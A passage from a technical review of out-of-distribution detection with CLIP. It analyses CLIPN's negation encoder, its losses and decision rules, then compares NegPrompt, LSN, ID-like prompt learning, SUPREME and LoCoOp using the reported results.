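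Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trace CLIP's trouble with negation partly to its training. Web captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, and a batch seldom contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model can do well by matching the content words and ignoring the rest.

CLIP's text encoder does register negation internally. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier on vectors from the encoder's fourth layer. It told the originals from the negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. This may show only that the encoder keeps track of words such as "no", but further training could build on that. Little of this information is reflected in CLIP's final text vectors. Plots in *Not Just What's There* (2026) show a sentence and its negation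 close together, while sentences about different things are well apart.

### The extra encoder

CLIPN keeps CLIP's image and text encoders fixed and adds a copy of the text encoder, which starts with CLIP's weights and changes during training. The original text encoder processes an ordinary description, such as "a photo of a dog", and the copy processes its negation. Because the original encoders stay the same, CLIPN classifies ID images as well as the original CLIP.

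Wang and colleagues tried two ways of writing the negation. In the handwritten version, the program picks a template at random for each caption from a pool that includes phrases such as "a photo without". The learned version replaces the negative words with 16 trainable vectors, which need not correspond to any English phrase. The number 16 was not chosen through a search, and xmed-lab, the group that released CLIPN's code, invites users on the code page to look for a better value.

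Wang and colleagues trained CLIPN on CC3M, which has 3,318,333 training pairs of images and captions according to Google AI's *Creating Conceptual Captions*. They went through it ten times in batches of 2,048, about 16,000 batches in all, using four ordinary high-end graphics cards. Miyai and colleagues regard this extra training as a drawback because it takes a lot of computation and makes the method harder to scale. But the training happens only once, and the encoder then works with any list of class names.

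Running the detector takes little more computation than running CLIP. The program encodes the class names and their negations in advance. For ImageNet, it then compares each image with 1,000 additional text vectors.

### Matching images with negations

Wang and colleagues use an image-text binary-opposite loss, here called the matching loss. Suppose one photograph in a batch has the caption "a dog on a beach" and another has "a red car". The loss is low when the dog photograph matches its own caption better than the negation of that caption, and matches the negation of "a red car" better than "a red car" itself.

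Let $f_i$ be the vector of image $i$, $g_j$ the vector of caption $j$, and $n_j$ the vector that the new encoder produces for the caption's negation. All have length 1, so their products are cosine similarities. A softmax over just two options gives the probability that image $i$ goes with the negation:

$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij} = \frac{e^{f_i \cdot n_j/\tau}}{e^{f_i \cdot g_j/\tau} + e^{f_i \cdot n_j/\tau}}$$

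For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\left(1-p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\right) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\log p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

The sum on the left covers each image with its own caption, which should match the image better than its negation does. The double sum covers each image with all the other captions, whose negations should be the better match.

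CLIPN adapts outlier exposure by treating the other 2,047 images in the batch as outliers for each caption, so nobody has to collect a separate set of unrelated images.

Only one in 2,048 possible pairs matches an image with its own caption, so a model that always chose the negation would be right 99.95% of the time. To prevent this, the loss gives the matching pairs as much total weight as all the others combined.

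The matching loss also sets a fixed standard for a match, which CLIP's contrastive training lacks. It treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no problem with a natural boundary at 50%. This should help with outliers that resemble just one ID class. For example, a photo of a stork may be much closer to "flamingo" than to the other ID names and so get a high MCM score. CLIPN can still reject the photo if it matches "no flamingo" better than "flamingo".

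However, the matching loss can be low even if the new encoder doesn't understand negation. Suppose an image has CLIP's typical similarities, 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the others, and a similarity of 0.2 to every negation. At $\tau = 0.01$, the odds would favour the right answer by about 22,000 to 1, both for its own caption and for each of the others. The new encoder could thus learn a cut-off for each text without representing the absence of anything. A good cut-off may be enough for rejecting outliers. Pokhrel and colleagues' correction also relies on a reference level, and it greatly improves CLIP's answers about negation.

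### Driving a caption and its negation apart

The text semantic-opposite loss, or separation loss, compares only texts. It is meant to move each negation away from its caption, which is useful because the new encoder begins as a copy of the old one and CLIP places a sentence close to its negation. The printed formula is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(2-\sum_{i}\lVert g_i-n_i\rVert\right)$$

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues write that the loss falls to 0 when all pairs are opposite, but the printed formula would then give almost −2. The bracket is evidently in the wrong place, and the intended loss is

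$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(2-\lVert g_i-n_i\rVert\right)$$

This is 2 minus the average distance between a caption and its negation. The two versions differ only by a constant, so the misprint would not affect training.

CLIPN's total loss is the sum of the matching and separation losses, which can't both reach their minimum. If a negation's embedding pointed exactly away from its caption's, an unrelated image with a similarity of 0.1 to the caption would have a similarity of −0.1 to the negation. The image would match the caption better, although the negation is the true description. CLIP's similarities are usually positive even for unmatched pairs, so nearly every image would match every caption better than its negation. Training therefore has to move the negation away from its caption while keeping it close enough to unrelated images to match them.

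### When two captions describe the same thing

The matching loss treats every other caption in the batch as false of the image, which is often wrong. CC3M's captions use general words in place of proper names (Sharma and Soricut, 2018, *Conceptual Captions*). A caption about a former Miss World on the red carpet became "actor on the red carpet", which would fit many other photographs. *FFF* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2024) found CC3M's captions repetitive. Even among 1,000 pairs, half as many as in a CLIPN batch, images commonly matched another image's caption better than their own, and some of those captions described them correctly.

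Suppose two photographs in a batch both have the caption "actor on the red carpet". For each photograph, the loss then favours the caption over the negation, because the caption is its own, and also the negation over the caption, because the same words belong to the other photograph. The weights settle the conflict. If $k$ of the other captions are identical to the image's own, its part of the loss is lowest when

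$$p^{\text{no}} = \frac{k}{N-1+k}$$

With one duplicate in a batch of 2,048, this is 0.05%, and with 100 duplicates it is 4.7%. Even if every caption in the batch were the same, it would be only 50%. Exact duplicates therefore do little harm, because the image's own caption has much more weight than any other.

Captions that describe the same thing less exactly may be a bigger problem. The new encoder can lower the loss by learning a strict cut-off, so that an image matches a caption better than its negation only if it is very similar to the caption's original image. An unusual photograph of a dog might then match "no dog" and look like an outlier.

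A caption that doesn't fit its own image is even worse, because it teaches the encoder that something absent is present, with 2,047 times the weight of an error involving another image's caption. Bulat and colleagues note that many CC3M captions may be unrelated to their images. When Alhamoud and colleagues wrote negated captions for fine-tuning CLIP, they used an object detector to check that the objects were present or absent as described, but CLIPN has no such check.

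### From "no" probabilities to a decision

For a test image, CLIPN computes two sets of probabilities. The ordinary class probabilities $p_i$ come from a softmax over the ID names and sum to 1. The "no" probabilities $q_i$ compare each class prompt with its own negation, so they can all be high or all be low. Wang and colleagues propose two rules for combining the two sets.

The simpler rule, competing-to-win, uses only the most probable class. It accepts the image if the "no" probability of that class is at most 50%, and the image's score is 1 minus that probability.

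The other rule, agreeing-to-differ, uses all the classes to calculate the probability of an additional, unknown class:

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1-\sum_i (1-q_i)\,p_i$$

Since the class probabilities add up to 1, this equals the average "no" probability, weighted by each class's probability. The rule rejects the image if the unknown class is more probable than every ID class. Its score is $1-p_{\text{unknown}}$.

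Take again the photograph of a fern that CLIP calls a dog with a probability of 0.73 and a cat with 0.27. Let the "no" probabilities be 0.9 for dog and 0.8 for cat. Then

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1-(0.1\times 0.73+0.2\times 0.27) \approx 0.87$$

This is higher than 0.73, so agreeing-to-differ rejects the image. Competing-to-win also rejects it, because the "no" probability for dog is above 50%.

The rules can disagree when CLIP confuses two ID classes. Suppose an image of a husky gets class probabilities of 0.50 for malamute and 0.45 for husky, with "no" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. The remaining 0.05 goes to classes whose "no" probability is close to 1. Competing-to-win uses only the malamute probabilities and rejects the image. Under agreeing-to-differ, the unknown class gets about 0.45, which is less than 0.50, so the system accepts the image but wrongly labels it malamute.

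Wang and colleagues call both rules threshold-free because the user doesn't need a sample of ID images to set a threshold. This is a practical advantage, but agreeing-to-differ has a weakness. It compares the unknown class's probability with the original class probabilities, without first reducing those by the "no" probabilities. If the fern's class probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, and both "no" probabilities were 0.9, the unknown class would get 0.90. The rule would accept the image because 0.95 is higher, even though both "no" probabilities are high.

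AUROC and FPR95 don't reveal such errors, because they depend only on the scores. The paper's evidence for the built-in decision is the number of CIFAR-100 outliers accepted when CIFAR-10 is ID. Agreeing-to-differ accepted 45, while thresholding the highest softmax probability at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 accepted 666, 410 and 171. A stricter threshold would have reduced the baseline's count further, and we can't tell which method is better without the number of ID images each rejected.

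### Results

On the standard ImageNet test with ViT-B/16, the image encoder of CLIP-B/16, Wang and colleagues report these averages of three training runs:

| Outlier set | AUROC, competing-to-win | FPR95, competing-to-win | AUROC, agreeing-to-differ | FPR95, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.88% | 28.58% | 95.27% | 23.94% |
| SUN | 89.38% | 31.64% | 93.93% | 26.17% |
| Places | 86.85% | 37.55% | 92.28% | 33.45% |
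| Textures | 78.28% | 56.59% | 90.93% | 40.83% |
| Average | 86.35% | 38.59% | 93.10% | 31.10% |

MCM's average AUROC of 90.8% and FPR95 of 42.7% come from OpenAI's version of CLIP. CLIPN started from a different version, so a fairer baseline scores each image by its highest similarity to any ID name in that version. This baseline has an AUROC of 88.82% and an FPR95 of 52.49%, and CLIPN's training lowers the FPR95 by about 21 points. NegLabel later achieved an FPR95 of 25.40% with no training.

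Competing-to-win has a lower FPR95 than MCM but also a lower AUROC, so the outliers it accepts tend to score high, often above typical ID images. A single mistaken "no" probability is enough to cause this, whereas agreeing-to-differ averages over several classes when CLIP is unsure. Using agreeing-to-differ instead raises average AUROC by almost 7 points without changing the model.

With the smaller ViT-B/32, agreeing-to-differ has an AUROC of 90.53% and an FPR95 of 40.07%, compared with 85.59% and 63.32% for the highest similarity. Wang and colleagues don't include MCM in this comparison.

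CLIPN's advantage is less consistent on small images. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its average FPR95 over three outlier sets is 47.75%, compared with 57.48% for ODIN, an older detector, but ODIN's is lower on two of the three. CLIPN also doesn't clearly beat ZOC, which guesses outlier names from each test image. When the classes of CIFAR-10 are divided between ID and outliers, CLIPN's AUROC is 90.1% and ZOC's is 93%. On CIFAR-100 they are about equal, at 82.5% and 82.1%. ZOC started from a version of CLIP that already did better on these tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

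The results also vary considerably between training runs. xmed-lab's code page lists three new ViT-B/16 runs of a slightly improved version with an additional, averaged "no" prompt. Their mean AUROC is 93.45% and mean FPR95 is 29.46%, but the individual runs have FPR95s of 32.8%, 26.0% and 29.6%. On Textures alone, FPR95 ranges from 34.7% to 45.1%. Many of the methods compared with CLIPN differ from one another by less than this spread.

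### What the separate parts contribute

Wang and colleagues tested the separation loss and the learned tokens by removing them. These are the AUROC figures for agreeing-to-differ:

| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching loss only, learned tokens | 93.08% | 91.61% | 89.83% | 89.52% | 91.01% |
| Both losses, handwritten negations | 92.75% | 91.55% | 89.65% | 92.15% | 91.53% |
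| Both losses, learned tokens | 95.27% | 93.93% | 92.28% | 90.93% | 93.10% |

The separation loss adds 2.1 points on average and helps on all four outlier sets. The learned tokens add 1.6 points, although the handwritten negations do better on Textures. Across xmed-lab's three runs of the improved version, average AUROC varied by 1.7 points and AUROC on Textures by almost 3, so the Textures result could be chance. The overall gains are slightly more reliable because each figure is an average of three runs.

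The learned tokens matter more with competing-to-win, where they raise the average AUROC from 81.05% to 86.35%. This may be because that rule depends on a single "no" probability, so an inaccurate one affects the result more.

Even the weakest version in the table has a higher AUROC than the highest-similarity baseline (88.82%), and most of the improvement doesn't depend on either refinement. These experiments don't establish whether the new encoder represents negation or merely provides a good cut-off for each class. Replacing its output with a fixed reference level for each class name, estimated from CC3M images, would help to tell which.

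### Specialised images

Wang and colleagues doubt whether CLIPN would work on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs, because the underlying CLIP model has been little tested on them. CLIPN's training gives another reason for doubt, because the new encoder learned negation from the captions of ordinary web images, which contain little about how a scan with a tumour differs from one without.

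A CLIP-like model made for medicine wouldn't necessarily solve this. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two such models on chest X-rays, first asking them to choose between two conditions and then to choose whether one condition was present or absent. Accuracy dropped by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH.

CLIPN has also done poorly with an unusual set of ID classes. In *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* (2024), the ID images were hateful pictures about Jews and Muslims, the ID names were hateful phrases, and the outliers were ordinary pictures. CLIPN's average FPR95 was 49.29%, which was better than MCM's 77.45% but worse than the 25.82% from using the highest similarity alone and NegLabel's 4.49%. The paper attributes the poor results of most detectors to the lack of clear boundaries between such abstract classes. The phrases are also very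 different from the captions in CC3M, so CLIPN's new encoder may not produce useful negations for them.

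## Can negative prompts be learned from a few images of the known classes?

CLIPN needed millions of captioned images to train its "no" encoder. Three other methods keep both of CLIP's encoders fixed and learn only prompts, using images of the in-distribution (ID) classes. This requires much less training, but ID images show only what the detector should accept, not where outliers lie.

Suppose a program learns a negative prompt for "dog" from dog photographs alone. If the prompt's text vector is very close to that of "dog", it will match wolves but also many dogs, and the mistake will show up on the training images. If the vector is far from everything, it will be useless because neither dogs nor outliers will match it. The 100 words that NegLabel's mining ranks highest fail in this way. Training can't correct this failure using the dog photographs, because they include no outliers. Each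 method's training loss therefore has to include an assumption about where outliers are.

### NegPrompt: near the class name but away from the images

*NegPrompt* assumes that outliers lie around the class names, in places where ID images do not. Li, Pang and colleagues train it in two stages in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). The first stage uses CoOp, an ordinary prompt-tuning method, to learn a positive prompt of 16 context vectors that all classes share. The second stage keeps this prompt fixed and learns two negative prompts, which start as copies of it. All classes share these too, and only the class name changes.

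For $K$ classes and $p$ negative prompts, let $g_i$ be the positive text vector of class $i$ and $n_{l,i}$ the vector of its $l$-th negative prompt. All vectors have length 1. The loss has three terms:

- The image term applies a softmax to an ID image's similarities with all the negative prompts and compares the result with a uniform distribution. If $q_{l,i}$ are the softmax probabilities, the term is $L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{pK}\sum_{l,i}\log q_{l,i}$, averaged over the training images.
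- The closeness term, $L_{\text{close}} = -\frac{1}{pK}\sum_{l,i} n_{l,i}\cdot g_i$, keeps each negative prompt near the positive prompt of its class.
- The diversity term, $L_{\text{div}}$, is the average similarity between different negative prompts of the same class, so lowering it moves them apart.

The total loss is $L_{\text{image}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{close}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{div}}$. The image term reverses outlier exposure by encouraging each ID image's probability to spread evenly over the negative prompts.

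The image term doesn't necessarily push the negative prompts away from ID images, although Li, Pang and colleagues write that it does. For a dog photograph and two negative prompts, one for "dog" and one for "cat", similarities of 0.28 and 0.18 and a temperature of 0.01 give a term of about 5.0. If both similarities are 0.10, the term falls to its minimum of 0.69. It is also 0.69 if both are 0.30, because a softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. The term stops the photograph from matching the negative prompt of its own class better than the others, but it doesn't limit how well the photograph matches all of them.

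In the experiments, the prompts still ended up in useful positions. On all four outlier sets of the standard ImageNet test, ID images on average matched a positive prompt best, and outliers matched a negative one best. The closeness term matters for this, and without it average AUROC falls from 94.81% to 91.55% and FPR95 rises from 23.01% to 27.06%. Without the diversity term, the figures are 92.89% and 26.53%. These experiments used the test outliers themselves, so the best weights may be slightly overfitted to them.

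The score is the MCM score with the negative prompts added to the denominator:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f\cdot g_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f\cdot g_j/\tau}+\sum_{l,j}e^{f\cdot n_{l,j}/\tau}}$$

where $f$ is the image vector. With 16 images per class and the ViT-B/16 image encoder, Li, Pang and colleagues report these results:

| Outlier set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 98.73% | 6.32% |
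| SUN | 95.55% | 22.89% |
| Places | 93.34% | 27.60% |
| Textures | 91.60% | 35.21% |
| Average | 94.81% | 23.01% |

NegPrompt's average FPR95 is about 16 points lower than CoOp's, which is a large reduction. The paper reports about 28 points because it miscalculates CoOp's average as 51.68%, when the four figures in its table average 38.94%. The comparison with MCM is less certain, because NegPrompt, like CLIPN, used the LAION-2B version of CLIP instead of OpenAI's.

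### Do the prompts transfer to other classes?

NegPrompt's negative prompts are templates shared across classes, so a user can insert the name of a class that had no training images. Li, Pang and colleagues tested this by training on images from only the first 100 ImageNet classes and then adding the names of the other 900. In ImageNet's usual order, the first 100 classes are all animals, so prompts learned from images of animals such as fish and birds also had to work for furniture and vehicles.

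Average AUROC fell only to 93.76%, and FPR95 rose to 25.86%. CoOp, which has no negative prompts, degraded more under the same restriction, and its FPR95 rose to 45.28%. This suggests that the negative prompts capture something general about the space around a class name.

Transfer worked less well when the ID and outlier classes both came from ImageNet. In one of four such tasks, the ID classes were 30 breeds of hunting dog and the outliers were other four-legged animals. Prompts trained on images from all the breeds had an FPR95 of 7.60%, but those trained on images from a tenth of the breeds had 19.89%. Scoring by the highest similarity to any class name, with no training, gave 8.69%. The transferred prompts were also worse than this method on average over the four tasks, with an FPR95 of 13.36% compared with 11.55%. The fully trained prompts averaged 8.18%.

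Learning the positive and negative prompts together, instead of in two stages, raised FPR95 on the standard test to 90.07% and lowered classification accuracy from about 72% to 62.8%. The negative prompts evidently need a fixed reference to stay close to during training.

### Learning to say no: other classes as stand-ins for outliers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSN (Learn to Say No). To learn a negative prompt for "dog", LSN uses images of the other ID classes as examples of "not a dog". The method relies on the assumption that what the prompt learns from those images also holds for outliers.

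The argument starts with a classifier for cats and horses. Pointed ears are enough to tell the two apart, so the classifier may learn nothing else about cats, in which case it will mistake a tiger for a cat because of its ears. A second classifier for "not a cat" might pick up other features, such as the shape of the face, that distinguish the tiger from a cat.

LSN trains the negative prompts with ordinary classification, but with the similarities reversed. If $n_i$ is the vector of a negative prompt for class $i$, and the image $f$ belongs to class $y$, the loss is

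$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\log\frac{e^{(1-f\cdot n_y)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{(1-f\cdot n_i)/\tau}}$$

LSN's loss is low when a dog photograph matches "not a dog" less well than it matches "not a cat", "not a horse" and so on. NegPrompt's image term is instead lowest when the photograph matches all the negative prompts equally. This is because "negative" means different things in the two methods. In LSN, a cat photograph should match "not a dog" because the description is true, whereas in NegPrompt, a negative prompt should match outliers near a class, and no ID image should match it especially well.

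This is why LSN can't simply add its negatives to the softmax, where a cat would match 999 true "not" prompts and look like an outlier. It looks instead for a "not" prompt that fits badly. The score is the highest softmax probability among the positive prompts minus the lowest among the negative prompts, with temperatures of 1 and 5. At such high temperatures, the score is approximately

$$S(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left[(s_{\max}-\bar{s})+\frac{\bar{n}-n_{\min}}{5}\right]$$

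where $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the highest and average similarities to the positive prompts, and $n_{\min}$ and $\bar{n}$ the lowest and average similarities to the negative ones. An ID image should have one class name that fits unusually well and one "not" prompt that fits unusually badly. A tiger may match "cat" well, but if "not a cat" also fits it, the second gap will be small. The division by 5 probably puts the two gaps on a similar scale, since the negative prompts were trained at five times the temperature of the positive ones.

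LSN learns three negative prompts for each class. To keep them different, it adds the absolute cosine similarity of each pair within a class to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. This pushes the vectors towards right angles to each other, so that each can respond to a different feature. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID, removing this term raises FPR95 from 8.56% to 10.73%. Learning three positive prompts instead of one doesn't help, so the benefit of negative prompts doesn't come just from having more prompts.

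### Is one shared "not" prompt too weak?

Nie and colleagues also compared shared prompts with prompts learned separately for each class. They scored images with either the positive or the negative prompts alone, again with 100 ImageNet classes as ID:

| Prompts | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, shared by all classes | 97.06% | 14.86% |
| Positive, separate for each class | 96.89% | 16.61% |
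| Positive, separate, without class names | 96.12% | 23.22% |
| Negative, shared by all classes | 82.27% | 81.27% |
| Negative, separate for each class | 95.47% | 21.94% |
| Negative, separate, without class names | 95.43% | 22.48% |

A single context shared by all classes works well for positive prompts because the class name already describes what to look for. It fails for negative prompts, which is consistent with CLIP's poor handling of negation. The shared context would have to negate any class name, and the text encoder seems unable to do that.

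The last row shows that separate negative prompts work equally well without the class names, so their learned vectors must contain all the information the detector needs about each class. These prompts may be better described as small classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors than as negated descriptions.

NegPrompt's shared prompts still work, at least in its own experiments. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' result, which applies to a shared prompt that has to express true negation by itself. NegPrompt doesn't require a cat to match "not a dog", and it always uses the negative prompts together with positive ones.

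Separate prompts for each class can't transfer to a class without training images, and they have many more values to learn. With 1,000 classes, three prompts per class and 16 vectors per prompt, LSN learns 48,000 vectors for its negatives, while NegPrompt learns 32. Nie and colleagues found that the negative prompts do poorly with few images and improve more than the positive ones with more images. They used 64 images per class for ImageNet-1k and 128 for smaller tasks, well above the usual few-shot limit of 16.

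On the standard test with ViT-B/16, LSN has an average AUROC of 92.96% and an FPR95 of 30.22%. It builds on CoCoOp, a version of CoOp that adjusts the prompt to each image. CoCoOp alone has an AUROC of 91.61% and an FPR95 of 38.63%. CLIPN's results are almost the same as LSN's, but its extra training took far more compute.

### ID-like prompts: outliers cut from ID images

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, create outliers from the training images. They want difficult ones that share features with an ID class, as a wolf does with a dog. The method has four steps:

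1. It cuts 256 random crops from each training image.
2. CLIP compares each crop with the name of the image's class.
3. The 32 most similar crops become ID training images, and the 32 least similar become outliers.
4. The method learns one prompt per ID class and 100 extra prompts for the outliers, which contain no class names.

A low-ranking crop of a dog photograph might show grass, a collar or part of a leg. The researchers expect such a crop to resemble near outliers because it comes from the same scene as the dog and may share some of the dog's features. They assume that a prompt that matches these fragments will also match whole objects of other kinds.

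The loss has a classification term for the ID crops, a term for the outlier crops and a term that keeps the 100 extra prompts different from one another. Let $u$ be the total softmax probability of the ID prompts for an outlier crop. Bai and colleagues found that $\log u$ worked slightly better as the outlier term than the more obvious $-\log(1-u)$. Both fall as $u$ falls.

The two formulas emphasise opposite crops. The pull towards the outlier prompts is proportional to $u$ under the first formula and to $1-u$ under the second. For a crop that CLIP scores as 99% ID, the strength is 0.99 under the first formula and 0.01 under the second. This may explain why the second works better. A supposed outlier that looks so much like an ID class often does show that class, and the second formula gives it little weight.

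Such mistakes are likely because the crops are only ranked against each other. If a dog fills the whole picture, even the 32 least dog-like crops show a dog. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that outliers taken from ID images often include parts of the object itself, especially when CLIP is unsure of the image's class. They give these uncertain images less weight in the outlier term and more in the classification term. Adding this to ID-like training with 16 images per class lowered FPR95 from 32.12% to 26.17%, but also lowered AUROC slightly, from 92.14% to 91.44%.

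Even imperfect crops can be better training outliers than real but unsuitable pictures. Bai and colleagues compared several sources of outliers, probably with 100 ImageNet classes as ID, and averaged the results over the four standard outlier sets:

| Training outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, one image per class | 95.12% | 24.94% |
| Crops, four images per class | 96.66% | 16.38% |
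| Textures | 94.07% | 28.07% |
| Places | 91.35% | 34.88% |
| iNaturalist | 87.15% | 41.12% |
| Bird photographs | 86.15% | 61.83% |
| Random noise | 85.68% | 57.15% |

Training on iNaturalist plants gave an FPR95 of 1.57% on plants but 81.29% on textures. Training on crops did better on average, even though Textures, Places and iNaturalist each had the advantage of also being a test set. Crops from many classes are varied, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that variety matters in outlier exposure.

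### ID-like results on ImageNet-1k

The detection score is $u$, the total probability of the ID prompts. This is NegLabel's score with 100 learned prompts in place of 10,000 words. With ViT-B/16 and four images per class, Bai and colleagues report an average AUROC of 94.36% and an FPR95 of 26.08%. Much of this performance comes from using the sum, since scoring with only the most probable ID prompt, with the same 100 extra prompts, gives an FPR95 of 42.51%.

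However, their average covers only iNaturalist, Places and Textures. They report SUN separately, with an AUROC of 91.64% and an FPR95 of 42.03%. With SUN included, the average AUROC is 93.68% and the average FPR95 is 30.07%. The paper's introduction gives a higher AUROC of 96.66% for ImageNet-1k, which matches the four-image result in the table above, not the main experiment.

Bai and colleagues excluded SUN because 145 of the 400 images they checked showed an ImageNet class. The objection is fair, since even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 34% on SUN if the sample is representative. But they kept Places in the average, even though they suspected it had the same problem, and a later check confirmed that it does. The method's gains come almost entirely from iNaturalist and Textures. On Places its FPR95 is 44.00%, compared with 44.69% for MCM. Bai and colleagues suggest that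 crops often contain plants, animals and textures but seldom resemble whole scenes.

### A comparison with equal numbers of images

The three papers used 16, 64 and 4 images per class, so their results aren't directly comparable. Yu and colleagues ran all three methods again on the standard test with ViT-B/16:

| Method | AUROC, 1 image | FPR95, 1 image | AUROC, 16 images | FPR95, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
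| CoOp (no negative prompts) | 90.63% | 42.38% | 91.99% | 35.09% |
| NegPrompt | 81.13% | 62.08% | 90.57% | 37.34% |
| LSN | 87.84% | 51.47% | 91.53% | 39.58% |
| ID-like | 91.67% | 34.72% | 92.14% | 32.12% |

MCM, which uses no images, has an AUROC of 90.66% and an FPR95 of 42.61% in the same experiments. With one image per class, NegPrompt and LSN are much worse than MCM. With 16, they have a lower FPR95 than MCM but still do worse than CoOp, which learns only positive prompts. ID-like training does best of the three and needs the fewest images, but its lead over CoOp with 16 images is small.

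NegPrompt's results differ most from those in its original paper. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist is 37.79% in the new tests, compared with 6.32% in the original. A difference in CLIP versions may explain part of the gap, since Yu and colleagues' MCM figures closely match those for OpenAI's model. They were also testing competitors of their own method. They combined LSN with LoCoOp, which uses background regions as outliers, instead of with CoCoOp, and gave it a quarter as many images as its designers used. The comparison shows that negative prompts learned from ID images can easily fail to help, but it doesn't prove that the original results are wrong.

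Two methods use language to supply some of the missing information. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) learns some outlier prompts with fixed labels, which bring in human knowledge, and others with learned labels. It pushes both kinds away from ID images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to identify the visual features that distinguish each class and adds them to the positive prompts.

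### Using the images without negative prompts

A few ID images can also improve detection without any guess about outliers. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its vector space, so an outlier image can be closer to a class name than real images of that class are. To address this, *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (Wang, Riddell and colleagues, 2025) adds an image prototype for each class, which is the average vector of its training images. It then averages the MCM scores for the class names and the prototypes.

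With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and all their training images, this lowers FPR95 from 32.58% to 24.18% without any prompt tuning. Most of the gain comes from the Textures dataset, where FPR95 falls from 41.22% to 17.66%. Images probably help most with surface patterns because class names describe objects.

The paper also proves that prototypes widen the average gap between ID and outlier scores, but the proof assumes that every outlier is equally similar to all ID classes. Such an outlier would already have the lowest possible MCM score, so the theorem leaves out the difficult cases and is weaker evidence than the measurements.

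The full method, SUPREME, also tunes the positive prompts and learns simple mappings between image and text vectors. With 16 images per class and ViT-B/16, it has an AUROC of 95.38% and an FPR95 of 20.70% on the standard test. Both are better than the published results of all three methods with negative prompts. Adding EOE's guessed outlier names to the finished detector lowers FPR95 by only about one point, to 19.63%, and slightly lowers AUROC.

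Near outliers remain difficult. Those in OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests, come from NINCO and SSB-hard. Wang, Riddell and colleagues report that SUPREME has an AUROC of 75.95% and an FPR95 of 71.44% on them. NegLabel has a lower FPR95, 69.45%, without using any ID images.

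## How does LoCoOp use background regions as outliers?

Like ID-like training, LoCoOp finds its outliers inside the training images, but it uses the regions that CLIP already divides each image into and learns no extra prompts. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed LoCoOp to correct a fault in CoOp, the standard prompt-tuning method.

### CoOp and the grass behind the dog

CLIP's accuracy depends on the wording around the class name. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), Zhou, Yang and colleagues found that adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points on one collection of object photographs. Their method, CoOp, learns the wording from labelled images.

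CoOp learns 16 context vectors of 512 numbers each, the same size as the vectors that represent ordinary words inside the text encoder. For each training image, it computes the class probabilities in the usual way and adjusts the context vectors to make the correct class more probable. Because all classes normally share these vectors, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. With 16 images per class, accuracy averaged over 11 datasets was about 15 percentage points higher than with handwritten prompts, and on satellite images it was more than 45 points higher.

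Tuning prompts for classification doesn't always help detection. On the standard ImageNet test with the MCM score, CoOp trained on one image per class has an FPR95 of 44.81%, slightly worse than the 42.82% for CLIP without prompt tuning. With 16 images per class, CoOp's FPR95 falls to 36.83%.

Miyai and colleagues blame the background, because CoOp's loss compares each class name with the vector of the whole image, which mixes the dog with the grass it stands on. Making "dog" more similar to this vector can also make it more similar to grass, so a photograph of an empty lawn may then match "dog". The evidence for this is indirect, mainly that results improve when training counteracts the effect. CoOp's learned vectors also overfit the classes used in training and work less well for other classes of the same dataset, according to *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022).

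### Finding the background

CLIP-B/16 divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of regions. Its last layer combines them into the single vector that CLIP compares with texts. Without this step, each of the 196 regions has its own vector in the same space as the text vectors, as Miyai, Yu and colleagues explain in *GL-MCM* (2023). CLIP can then classify a region as it classifies an image, without further training.

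LoCoOp processes each training image in three steps:

1. It computes the probability of each of the 1,000 class names for each region, using the current learned prompts.
2. It ranks the class names for each region. If the image's correct class is not among the top 200, the region counts as background.
3. It adds a term to CoOp's loss that falls as the class probabilities of the background regions become more even.

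The cutoff of 200 is lenient because a single region is hard to classify. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and a patch that shows only an ear may match dozens of wrong breeds better than the right one. Miyai and colleagues suggest using such knowledge of the classes to choose the cutoff. With 200 classes or fewer, the cutoff would have to be lower, or no region could count as background.

In symbols, let $f_i$ be the vector of region $i$, $g_m$ the text vector of class $m$, and $y$ the correct class. The probabilities for region $i$ are

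$$p_i(m) = \frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_m/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{f_i\cdot g_k/\tau}}$$

and the set of background regions is

$$J = \{\,i : \text{the rank of } y \text{ in } p_i \text{ is above } 200\,\}$$

The total loss is CoOp's loss minus the average entropy of the background regions, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25:

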